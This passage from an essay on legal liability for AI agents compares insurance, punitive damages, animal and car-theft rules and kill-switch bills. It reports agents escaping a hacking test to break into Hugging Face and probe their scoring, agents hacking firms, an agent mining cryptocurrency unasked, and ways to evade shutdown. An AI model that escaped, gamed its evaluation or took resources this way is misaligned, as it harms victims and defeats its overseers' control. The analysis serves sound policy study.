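These bonds were small compared with the damage a well can do. In the invented example, a $25,000 bond would hardly matter, since a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of losing it is worth $250 a year. A bond that size can matter more for a well, because every well eventually runs dry and needs plugging, so a producer that planned to abandon its wells was almost certain to forfeit the bond. The Texas evidence therefore applies less to rare accidents, the main worry with AI agents, than to predictable clean-up costs.

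### Compulsory insurance

A company with $200,000 has little reason to insure itself against a $1,000,000 accident. Full cover for an untethered agent would cost about $20,000 a year, ignoring the insurer's expenses, while the company's own expected loss is $4,000 a year. Four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. The companies that most need insurance will buy it only if the law requires them to, as it does with drivers.

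Suppose the law requires $1,000,000 of insurance cover and the insurer can see whether the agent is tethered. The insurer charges $20,000 for an untethered agent and $10,000 for a tethered one. The tether costs $4,000, so the company again pays $20,000 without it or $14,000 with it. The company therefore buys the tether, even though it could never pay for the accident on its own.

If the insurer cannot tell which companies tether their agents, it has to charge them all the same premium. Each company then saves $4,000 by not tethering, so none do, and the premium settles at $20,000. This can be worse than having no insurance. A company with $500,000 would tether its agent if it were uninsured, because it has enough to lose, but not if it were fully insured at a flat premium. Shavell proves more generally that full compulsory cover leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe care,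 and to no care if they cannot.

Insurers often deal with this by making the customer pay the first part of each loss. In the example, that part would have to be more than $400,000 to make the tether worthwhile, which the company with $200,000 could not pay.

Even a flat premium discourages companies from running low-value agents. A company that must pay $20,000 a year for insurance will switch off an agent that earns less than that, while an uninsured company with $200,000 in assets would run any agent that earns more than $4,000.

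### Underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations provide the best test of how much pricing matters. US rules of 1988 required tank owners to show that they could pay at least $1 million for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana soon set up state funds that paid for clean-ups. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, however old or corroded it was, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to find private insurance.

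Private insurers charged according to risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) lists one insurer's annual premiums, which ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Extra leak detection and corrosion protection each earned a 10% discount, and an earlier leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%.

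Yin and colleagues compared reported leaks in the three states over fourteen years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. In an average year, 6.51 of every hundred Michigan facilities had a leak before the change and 2.56 did afterwards. Leaks also became rarer in Illinois (from 5.23 to 2.82) and Indiana (from 3.62 to 1.84), partly because federal standards for tanks were becoming stricter. Yin and colleagues credit the switch with reducing Michigan's leaks by more than 20% relative to the other states, which prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years. At $125,000 each, these would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Owners prevented them mainly by closing or replacing the tanks most likely to leak.

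Only one state changed its policy, and it started with the most leaks, so it had more room to improve. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks to keep their premiums down. The researchers doubt this, because inspectors check a site when a tank is closed and the penalty for not reporting was $11,000 a day. The owners were insured both before and after 1995, so the study tests risk-based prices against a flat fee and does not show how insured owners compare with uninsured ones.

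*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) compares compulsory insurance with fines after a leak and with direct rules for managing fuel tanks. Small firms avoid fines by going bankrupt, and regulators lack the staff to check whether every firm follows the rules, but they can check much more easily that a firm is insured. The paper finds that insurance reduced leaks of toxic fuel. A regulator of AI agents would also find insurance easier to check, and could leave the inspection of permissions to the insurer.

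### Can an insurer see the tether?

Insurers could price coverage for tanks well because a tank's age and walls are easy to check and change slowly. Some of an agent's safeguards are also easy to check. An insurer can ask for a list of the accounts the agent can reach, test whether it can be stopped, and verify that the logs exist. But a company can widen the agent's permissions a minute after the inspection, and it is as hard for an insurer as for a court to know whether an employee reads what he approves.

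A company could let its insurer check its agent's settings continuously, much as some drivers let insurers record their speed. Insurers could not do this with steel tanks. The insurer could also make cover conditional on the settings staying unchanged. But refusing to pay when the company breaks that condition would punish the company and leave the victim without the insurance money. The law could make the insurer pay the victim first and then reclaim the money from the company, but a company with $200,000 could not repay $1,000,000.

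Insurers have so far been cautious about covering AI. Ordinary business liability policies in the United States cover injury and damage to physical property. Their standard wording does not count electronic data as physical property, so they would seldom pay for a deleted database even without an AI exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI claims. One of Berkley's clauses would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions then.

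Some specialists have moved in the other direction. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for lawsuits over AI tools that perform worse than expected. A typical case would be a chatbot whose answers became less accurate over time. Such a policy may not cover an agent like the gym user's, which did not underperform.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, also launched in 2025. It combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard, and it intends to offer better terms for safer agents. The example requires this arrangement, in which the insurer checks whether an agent is attributable and under control and sets the price accordingly. The company's record is too short to show whether its audits predict accidents. Its customers also buy insurance voluntarily, so they are probably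 more careful than average and have enough money to want it.

A further difficulty is that many agents run on the same few models. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that the failure of one model could affect many applications at once. If a thousand insured agents each have an independent 2% chance of a $1,000,000 accident, the insurer pays about $20 million in a normal year and can plan for it. If one flaw instead causes all thousand accidents together once every fifty years, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the bad year. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

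### Harm too large for anyone to pay

No company or insurer could pay for the worst accidents that people fear from AI. Weil and colleagues mention the failure of an AI system controlling critical infrastructure, with damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose the untethered agent in the example also has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, half the expected harm from ordinary accidents. But a company with $5 million can lose no more than that, so the risk of disaster adds only 50 cents a year to its expected costs.

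Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system caused harm that the company could pay for, but the same failing could have led to something far worse, courts would add punitive damages to charge for the possible disaster in advance. In the example, the untethered agent has an ordinary accident once in fifty years on average, so the court would add fifty times $10,000, or $500,000, to the $1,000,000 award.

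If a tether halves both dangers, the added damages remain $500,000 per accident, but accidents are half as frequent.

| | Untethered | Tethered |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | $0 | $4,000 |
| Damages for ordinary accidents | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Added damages for the risk of disaster | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Company's yearly cost | $30,000 | $19,000 |

The company would now pay up to $15,000 a year for a tether, compared with $10,000 under ordinary strict liability. It would therefore buy a $12,000 tether that it would otherwise have refused.

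The calculation depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If it were one in a hundred thousand, the added damages would be $50 million, and a jury would have no past disasters from which to work out which figure is closer. An award of fifty times the compensation would also far exceed what the Supreme Court normally allows. The proposal also needs smaller accidents to come first, because if an agent's first serious failure were the disaster, its user or operator would never have paid for the risk beforehand.

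The proposal also increases damages, but this has no effect on a company that already could not pay them. A company with exactly $1,000,000 would lose everything after an ordinary accident, so the extra $500,000 would not affect its decision. Weil and colleagues therefore also recommend requiring insurance for certain uses of AI. Some states, including New York and California, do not let people insure against punitive damages and would have to make an exception.

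Another model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires each American nuclear plant to carry the largest private insurance available, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any remaining damages.

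A pool like this guarantees victims a large sum but can weaken each member's reason to be careful. If the thousand companies in the earlier example shared every loss equally, a $1,000,000 accident would cost the company responsible only $1,000, and a tether would save it $10 a year. The nuclear industry reduces this problem by having private insurance pay before the pool does and by monitoring its members' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded an institute that inspects plants and compares their safety, since each operator stood to pay for the others' mistakes.

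The developers of the most advanced models are few enough to watch one another, but far too many people and companies run agents for them to do the same. Cristian Trout proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the government insure developers against the largest risks and charge each one a fee based on experts' estimates of the danger it poses. Developers would then have a reason to reduce the risk every year, without waiting for an accident. But the fee would be only as accurate as the estimates, and developers would have a reason to argue that the estimates were too high.

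### Charging someone richer

The law can also extend liability to a wealthier party that does business with the principal. Economists have studied this mostly for banks that lend to polluters. A bank that might have to pay for its borrower's accidents will want to know how careful the borrower is. If the bank can observe this, it can make care a condition of the loan, which has an effect similar to insurance with a premium that reflects the risk.

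Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that the result is less clear when the bank cannot observe the borrower's care. As Shavell summarises the argument, a liable lender has a reason to make the owners put more of their own money into the business, which gives them more to lose. But it will also charge the borrower for the risk, which leaves the borrower with less to lose. Pitchford concluded that lenders should generally bear only part of the liability. In the invented example the second effect is tiny, because a $12,000 charge could change the decisions only of companies with between $400,000 and $412,000, which it would push below the threshold.

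An American appeals court tried something like this in the 1990 *Fleet Factors* case. It said that a lender could be liable for cleaning up a borrower's toxic waste if the lender was involved enough in management that it could influence how the borrower handled the waste. Banks complained that this punished them for watching their borrowers closely, and in 1996 Congress limited the rule to lenders that actually took part in managing the business. Sykes's warning about employers thus applied to lenders too.

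Banks matter less for AI agents, because running an agent often requires no loan. But even the poorest principal needs a model and a computer to run it on, and most people get these through an account with a large company. If that provider were liable for whatever its customer could not pay, it would have a reason to ask for proof of insurance before letting a small company run fifty agents, and to charge more for agents with broad permissions. Unlike a bank, it can also observe much of what the agent does and cut off its access. A principal could avoid such a provider by downloading an open model and running it on his own machine, and then no richer party would be liable for what he could not pay.

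## When the principal has lost control of the agent

A principal who is easy to find and able to pay may still be unable to stop its agent. Loss of control means that no principal can direct or stop the agent any longer, for example because it has copied itself to computers its owner cannot reach. This raises the questions of whether the principal still owes damages for what the agent does next, and whether that liability still influences anyone, since charging the former owner does not make the agent more careful.

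Liability has to do most of its influencing before the principal loses control. A zoo that must pay for whatever an escaped tiger does has a reason to buy better locks while the tiger is still inside. Arbel and colleagues object that liability deters nobody where preventing the harm was impracticable, as in their story of the household whose assistant used a defence contractor's network, and that it may then seem unfair. That is a fair point about a single act that nobody could have expected, but an agent's owner can usually make an escape less likely, and can also decide not to run the agent.

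Suppose that in the invented example, the untethered agent's 2% yearly chance of causing a $1,000,000 accident is made up of 0.5 percentage points while the company controls it and 1.5 points after it escapes. The tethered agent escapes less often, but tethers sometimes fail, so its 1% chance is made up of 0.5 points while the company controls it and 0.5 points after it escapes.

| | Untethered | Tethered |
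|---|---|---|
| Tether | $0 | $4,000 |
| Expected harm while the company has control | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm after it has lost control | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Company's yearly cost if liability ends with control | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Company's yearly cost if liability continues | $20,000 | $14,000 |

The company buys the tether if it stays liable after losing control of the agent. If its liability ends with control, it would not buy even a cheaper tether, because in this version the tether prevents only harm that comes after an escape, for which the company would owe nothing.

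Ending liability at that point would also encourage companies to claim that they had lost control. Most of the evidence would be in the company's own logs, and a company that kept none could say that it had lost control of its agent weeks before the accident.

### Runaway employees, cars and animals

Courts and legislators have long had to decide who pays when an employee, a car or an animal is no longer under the control of the person in charge. Lawyers say that an employee who leaves the scope of his employment is on a frolic. The term comes from an English case of 1834 in which a cart had knocked down a pedestrian. The judge said that a master does not pay for a servant who is "going on a frolic of his own".

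Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* (June 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Yao calls it "autonomous drift" when an agent changes its intermediate goals, or starts new actions, without checking with its user. The main example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to harm himself, although nobody asked it to. Yao would end the user's vicarious liability once the agent drifts and make the developer strictly liable for a design defect, because the developer built a system that could abandon the user's plan without having to ask.

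To decide whether an agent had drifted, courts would check its log for a chain of subgoals and actions that connects an objective set by a human to the harmful step. If the chain exists, the agent has not drifted, even if it used a method nobody authorised. By this test, the gym agent of August 2026 did not drift, because cancelling the stranger's reservation was a way to move its user up the list.

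Suppose that, in the example, all the harm after loss of control counts as drift. The company then compares $5,000 with $9,000 and leaves the agent untethered. The developer expects to pay $15,000 a year without a tether and $5,000 with one, so it would spend up to $10,000 a year to have the agent tethered. A developer that hosts the agent can build the tether in. The developer of a model that anyone can download can't do this, and the company could add a tether but no longer has a reason to. Yao reduces this problem by making operators answer for autonomy that they knowingly granted, and by letting courts hold missing logs against whoever was in charge of keeping them.

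Car owners, too, sometimes escape liability when a thief is driving. Under section 7(3) of Germany's Road Traffic Act, somebody who uses a car without its keeper's knowledge and consent is liable in the keeper's place. The keeper remains liable if his own fault made this possible, for instance because he left the car unlocked with the key inside. American courts have disagreed about liability when the key was left in the vehicle. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), the federal appeals court in Washington held a truck's owner liable after his employee had left it in an alley with the key in the switch and a thief had run somebody over. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's highest court held that a car owner who had made much the same mistake was not liable.

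The German rule would work well in the example if courts treated leaving the agent untethered as a fault. The company would pay $20,000 a year without a tether and $9,000 with one, because it would owe nothing for escapes that happened despite its care. Tethering would save it $11,000 a year, compared with $6,000 under strict liability. But the victims of those escapes would bear $5,000 a year, and it might be hard to prove that someone whose agent was attacked or abandoned was at fault.

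The strictest rule concerns dangerous animals. Under the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species must pay for the damage it does, however careful he was. If the animal gets away, he remains its keeper, and therefore liable, until somebody else becomes its keeper. Someone who takes the animal in only to prevent damage or to return it does not become its keeper by doing so.

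In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook proposes treating the user of an escaped agent like the keeper of an animal. He suggests that a "dangerous species" could include agents with known criminal tendencies, agents without safeguards, and agents built on open models that nobody has tested for misuse. Krook would require knowledge of the danger in every case, but the Act requires it only for animals of ordinary species that have a dangerous characteristic. A tiger's keeper cannot avoid liability by showing that the tiger had always been gentle. Legislators could similarly list dangerous kinds of agents, such as those with unrestricted access to a computer's command line, and a user's ignorance of the danger would then be no defence.

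The Act can impose strict liability even for ordinary animals. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), some horses took fright, broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The trial judge found that the owners had not been careless, but the House of Lords held by three to two that they had to pay the injured driver.

These rules probably differ because the victims differ in whom else they can sue.

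| What got away | Whom else the victim can sue | Does the person formerly in charge still pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee on a frolic | The employee | Generally only for his own carelessness |
| Stolen car, under German law | The thief | Only if his fault made the theft possible |
| Dangerous animal, under the Animals Act | Usually nobody | Yes, even if he was careful |

An AI agent can escape control in more than one of these ways. If an outsider takes it over, perhaps by planting instructions on a web page the agent reads, the outsider resembles a car thief, and the German rule fits. If the agent escapes on its own, the victim has no thief or employee to sue, so the animal rule is the closer model. Yao's rule would let the victim sue the developer instead, which helps if the developer is solvent and within a court's jurisdiction.

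### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known escape so far happened in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

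Hugging Face reported the break-in in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had caused it. The public learned whose agents they were from the developer, which presumably had records that no outsider could see. OpenAI was the user, operator and developer, so nobody had to work out which of the three should pay, and it could probably afford to compensate Hugging Face. The escape happened even though OpenAI was easy to sue.

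We can learn little from one incident about how much liability helps in general, because nobody knows how many escapes the fear of lawsuits has prevented. OpenAI may also have doubted that it would owe anything, since courts had not yet ruled on such a case. Nor had it lost control for good, since it moved to contain the agents once it learned what they had done. The failure was that nobody who could have stopped the agents during the attack knew that they needed stopping. Under Yao's test the agents may not even have drifted, because OpenAI had prompted them to look for advanced ways of breaking into systems, and learning how their evaluation awarded points is a way to do well in it.

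Legal claims followed, some over other incidents. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports new lawsuits, investigations and actions by American states after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others hacked companies and interfered with government websites without their makers' knowledge. The legal experts he cites think liability is clear in some cases. But courts have not fully tested how existing law applies, and it is hard to prove what a company intended or knew.

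Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he thought state accident law and the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. An FTC investigation of several AI companies became public on the day of the hearing. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI's disclosure, so the break-in cannot have prompted it.

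Members of Congress also proposed new laws, among them Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several others, including the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House announced in September. The act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Such guidelines could strengthen liability even if they were voluntary, because a court deciding what counts as due care could compare a company's conduct with them.

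### Recapture, reporting and silence

Liability can still change what a principal does after an escape if someone can find the agent. Suppose the company in the invented example learns that its agent has escaped and now has a 50% chance of causing the $1,000,000 accident. The company could track it down for $60,000. If the company remains liable and expects victims to trace only 30% of accidents, finding the agent saves it $150,000 in expected damages. If its liability ended with the escape, it would have no financial reason to look for the agent.

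The company often cannot catch the agent without help from the cloud providers whose computers the agent is using. Likely victims could also protect themselves if they knew about the danger. Suppose a public warning would halve the chance of an accident but also guarantee that victims could identify the company.

| | Company stays silent | Company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $500,000 | $250,000 |
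| Attribution probability | 30% | 100% |
| Damages the company expects to pay | $150,000 | $250,000 |

The company saves $100,000 by not giving a warning that would prevent $250,000 of harm. A rule that ended liability when the agent escaped would remove this reason to stay silent, but it would also remove the company's reasons to keep the agent under control and to try to recapture it after an escape.

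Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell suggested a better solution in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). People who report their own offences should pay slightly less than they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. This does not weaken deterrence, because offenders could already keep quiet and expect to pay about the same. In the example, the company would report if courts reduced its damages by more than 40%. With a 50% reduction, it would expect to pay $125,000, and victims' uncompensated losses would fall from $350,000 to $125,000 because the warning prevents so much harm.

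Kaplow and Shavell were writing about fines, and a government that reduces a fine gives up only its own money. A discount on damages, however, reduces the victims' compensation, so anyone harmed despite the warning would recover only half their loss. American antitrust law, which triples damages, offers a possible solution. Since 2004, a company that has reported a cartel to the Justice Department under its leniency programme, and that helps the victims with their lawsuits, owes only the actual damage it caused. If hiding an escape likewise tripled the damages, the company would expect to pay $450,000 for staying silent, so it would report the escape and pay for the harm in full.

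Neither method does much to make a company with only $200,000 report. It expects to lose $30,000 by staying silent and $50,000 by reporting. Tripling the damages does not change these amounts, and a discount would make reporting cheaper only if it cut the bill below $120,000.

Any credit should also depend on how quickly the principal reports. OpenAI identified its agents only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public, and investigators might have found the connection without OpenAI's help, so full credit would have been too generous. But if companies got no credit once a victim had noticed an attack, they would have a reason to wait and see whether anyone could trace it to them. A discount that shrinks with each day of delay seems a reasonable compromise.

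Chris Painter of METR asked at the September hearing for more public information about incidents like this one, so that others could learn from them. Most of that benefit goes to companies other than the one that reports, so even a company with nothing to fear from a lawsuit may report too little. This is an argument for a duty to report, enforced by a fine, in addition to a discount.

### Agents that outlive their principals

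Continuing liability assumes that the principal still exists. Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it harms somebody. The owner didn't plan this, unlike the founders who deliberately gave up ownership of their organisations. A victim might claim against the owner's estate, but by then the heirs may have spent the money. If the untethered agent in the example ran for ten years after its owner's death, its expected harm would be $200,000, and the owner would have had little financial reason to care.

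Leibo and colleagues look to maritime law. Ships can do a lot of damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind several shell companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself. If the owner does not defend it and pay, the court sells the ship or its cargo to compensate the victim. A court could similarly seize an orphan agent's money or "arrest" its software.

Arresting software would achieve much less than arresting a ship. A shipowner must deal with the court to get his ship back, but an agent's other copies can carry on without the seized one. The agent's money and server contracts are better targets because it cannot copy them. A court can also usually find the company that rents out the servers. That company could ask every customer for the name of a living person once a year, and switch off the agents of those who did not reply.

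An owner could also give the agent permissions that expire unless somebody renews them. This takes little effort, but the owner has to arrange it while he is alive, and liability gives him only a weak reason to do so. Legislators might therefore have to require it, at least for agents that can earn and spend money. Without such a rule, a dangerous agent could become one of Weinstock's "wolves" because its owner had died.

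### Sanctions on the agent itself

Arbel and colleagues think the law should also put pressure on the agents themselves. They imagine a Walmart employee going on a murderous rampage when the law can hold only Walmart responsible. Walmart usually cannot predict such a crime or watch every employee constantly. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the crime by not committing it. Humans likewise cannot predict many of an AI agent's decisions, or check them without losing the benefit of using an agent.

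Arbel and colleagues' argument that sanctions could work relies only on how agents behave. An agent already adapts to obstacles. If one tool fails, it tries another, and if its own hardware is slow, it may move the work elsewhere. So if breaking the law makes its goal harder to reach, a competent agent will tend to avoid breaking it, whether or not it gives the law any weight. Arbel and colleagues would use money to create this effect. Agents need computing power, which somebody has to pay for. Agents would hold money through A-corps, and courts could confiscate it when an A-corp did harm.

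The sanction must also fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins are content as long as either prospers, punishing only one does not work either, so the law has to treat them as a single person. Two copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

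Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve this without anyone having to look inside the agents. The agent that manages an A-corp's money has a reason to share access only with agents that pursue the same goals, because others might waste the money or get the company sued. A-corps that choose badly run out of money and disappear. Each one that survives should act like a single agent with consistent aims, so a court can usefully fine it.

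Some readers will object that punishing AI agents is pointless because they feel neither fear nor pain. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument needs only agents that behave as if they had goals. Another objection is that an agent might behave well until it had enough resources to do something terrible, and that A-corps would help it get them. They answer that a dangerous agent would seek resources anyway, and that courts can monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets. They add that agents with a legal way to prosper have less to gain from rebelling, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping one that rebelled. They also respond to the fear that A-corps would end up controlling much of the economy, arguing that the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and restrict what they do.

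Krook doubts that punishment has any meaning for software. Punishing one copy doesn't stop a user from starting another, and punishing the whole model also punishes many copies that did nothing wrong. He accepts that fines could bankrupt an A-corp but thinks gaps would remain, so the law still needs to hold users liable.

Two of those gaps are financial. An A-corp's human owner can take out its money, so a fine may cost the owner a lot and the agent nothing. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful agents spend some of the money on goals of their own, as a kind of salary. An A-corp may also be judgment-proof, as any company can be, because it has too little money to lose. Suppose a shortcut is worth $500 to an agent's goals and has a 1% chance of causing an accident. If the A-corp has $200,000 and a court would take all of it, the expected loss is $2,000 and the agent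 should avoid the shortcut. If the A-corp has $5,000, the expected loss is only $50 and the agent should take it.

Escaped agents are the hardest to sanction. Arbel and colleagues argue that a copy that escaped without an A-corp would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers prefer customers they can sue. This would hinder an agent that has to pay for what it needs, but some agents can steal it. Krook mentions an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during its training without being asked to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own test, so they did not have to pay for computing power. Sanctions therefore seem most useful against agents that still do business openly.

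### A duty to keep a shutdown switch

Liability has the least effect on harm too large for anyone to pay for, even through an insurance pool like the nuclear industry's. Legislators can address this danger directly by requiring companies to remain able to stop their systems.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report certain incidents to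 the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still before a House committee in late November.

The duty would apply before any accident, and nobody would have to trace harm to the company or prove that it was careless. The company also could not decide that a switch was too expensive for the harm it prevented, as a liable company may decide about a tether. But a developer might hesitate to use its switch, because shutting down a model that thousands of businesses rely on would cost it a great deal of revenue. Liability for whatever the model did in the meantime would give the developer a reason to act without waiting for the government's order.

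The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors cite as a reason for it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Unreleased models may most need a switch, since their developers are still finding out what they can do.

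Critics have raised more general doubts. Senator John Kennedy tried in September to speed up a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would let companies decide whether to use the switch. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and wanted a committee to study the risks first. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what the switches would turn off and when this would be justified.

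Whether a kill switch would work depends on what it turns off. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping a system in one building could be trivially easy, by cutting the power or the internet connection. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", the small program that gives the model its memory, instructions and tools. If OpenAI cut off its model, the harness could use one from Anthropic or Google instead, or a Chinese one. The harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, spread over several computers. He thinks the only sure way to stop such an agent would be to shut down the internet.

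That is the extreme case, because most agents depend on accounts that somebody can close. But his point shifts attention from the developer to the operator or user, who sets up the harness and knows where it runs. The Kill Switch Act puts no duty on a company like the one in the example, which runs a single agent on somebody else's model. Whether that company keeps a working way to stop its agent depends on whether it expects to pay for what the agent does after the company loses control of it.
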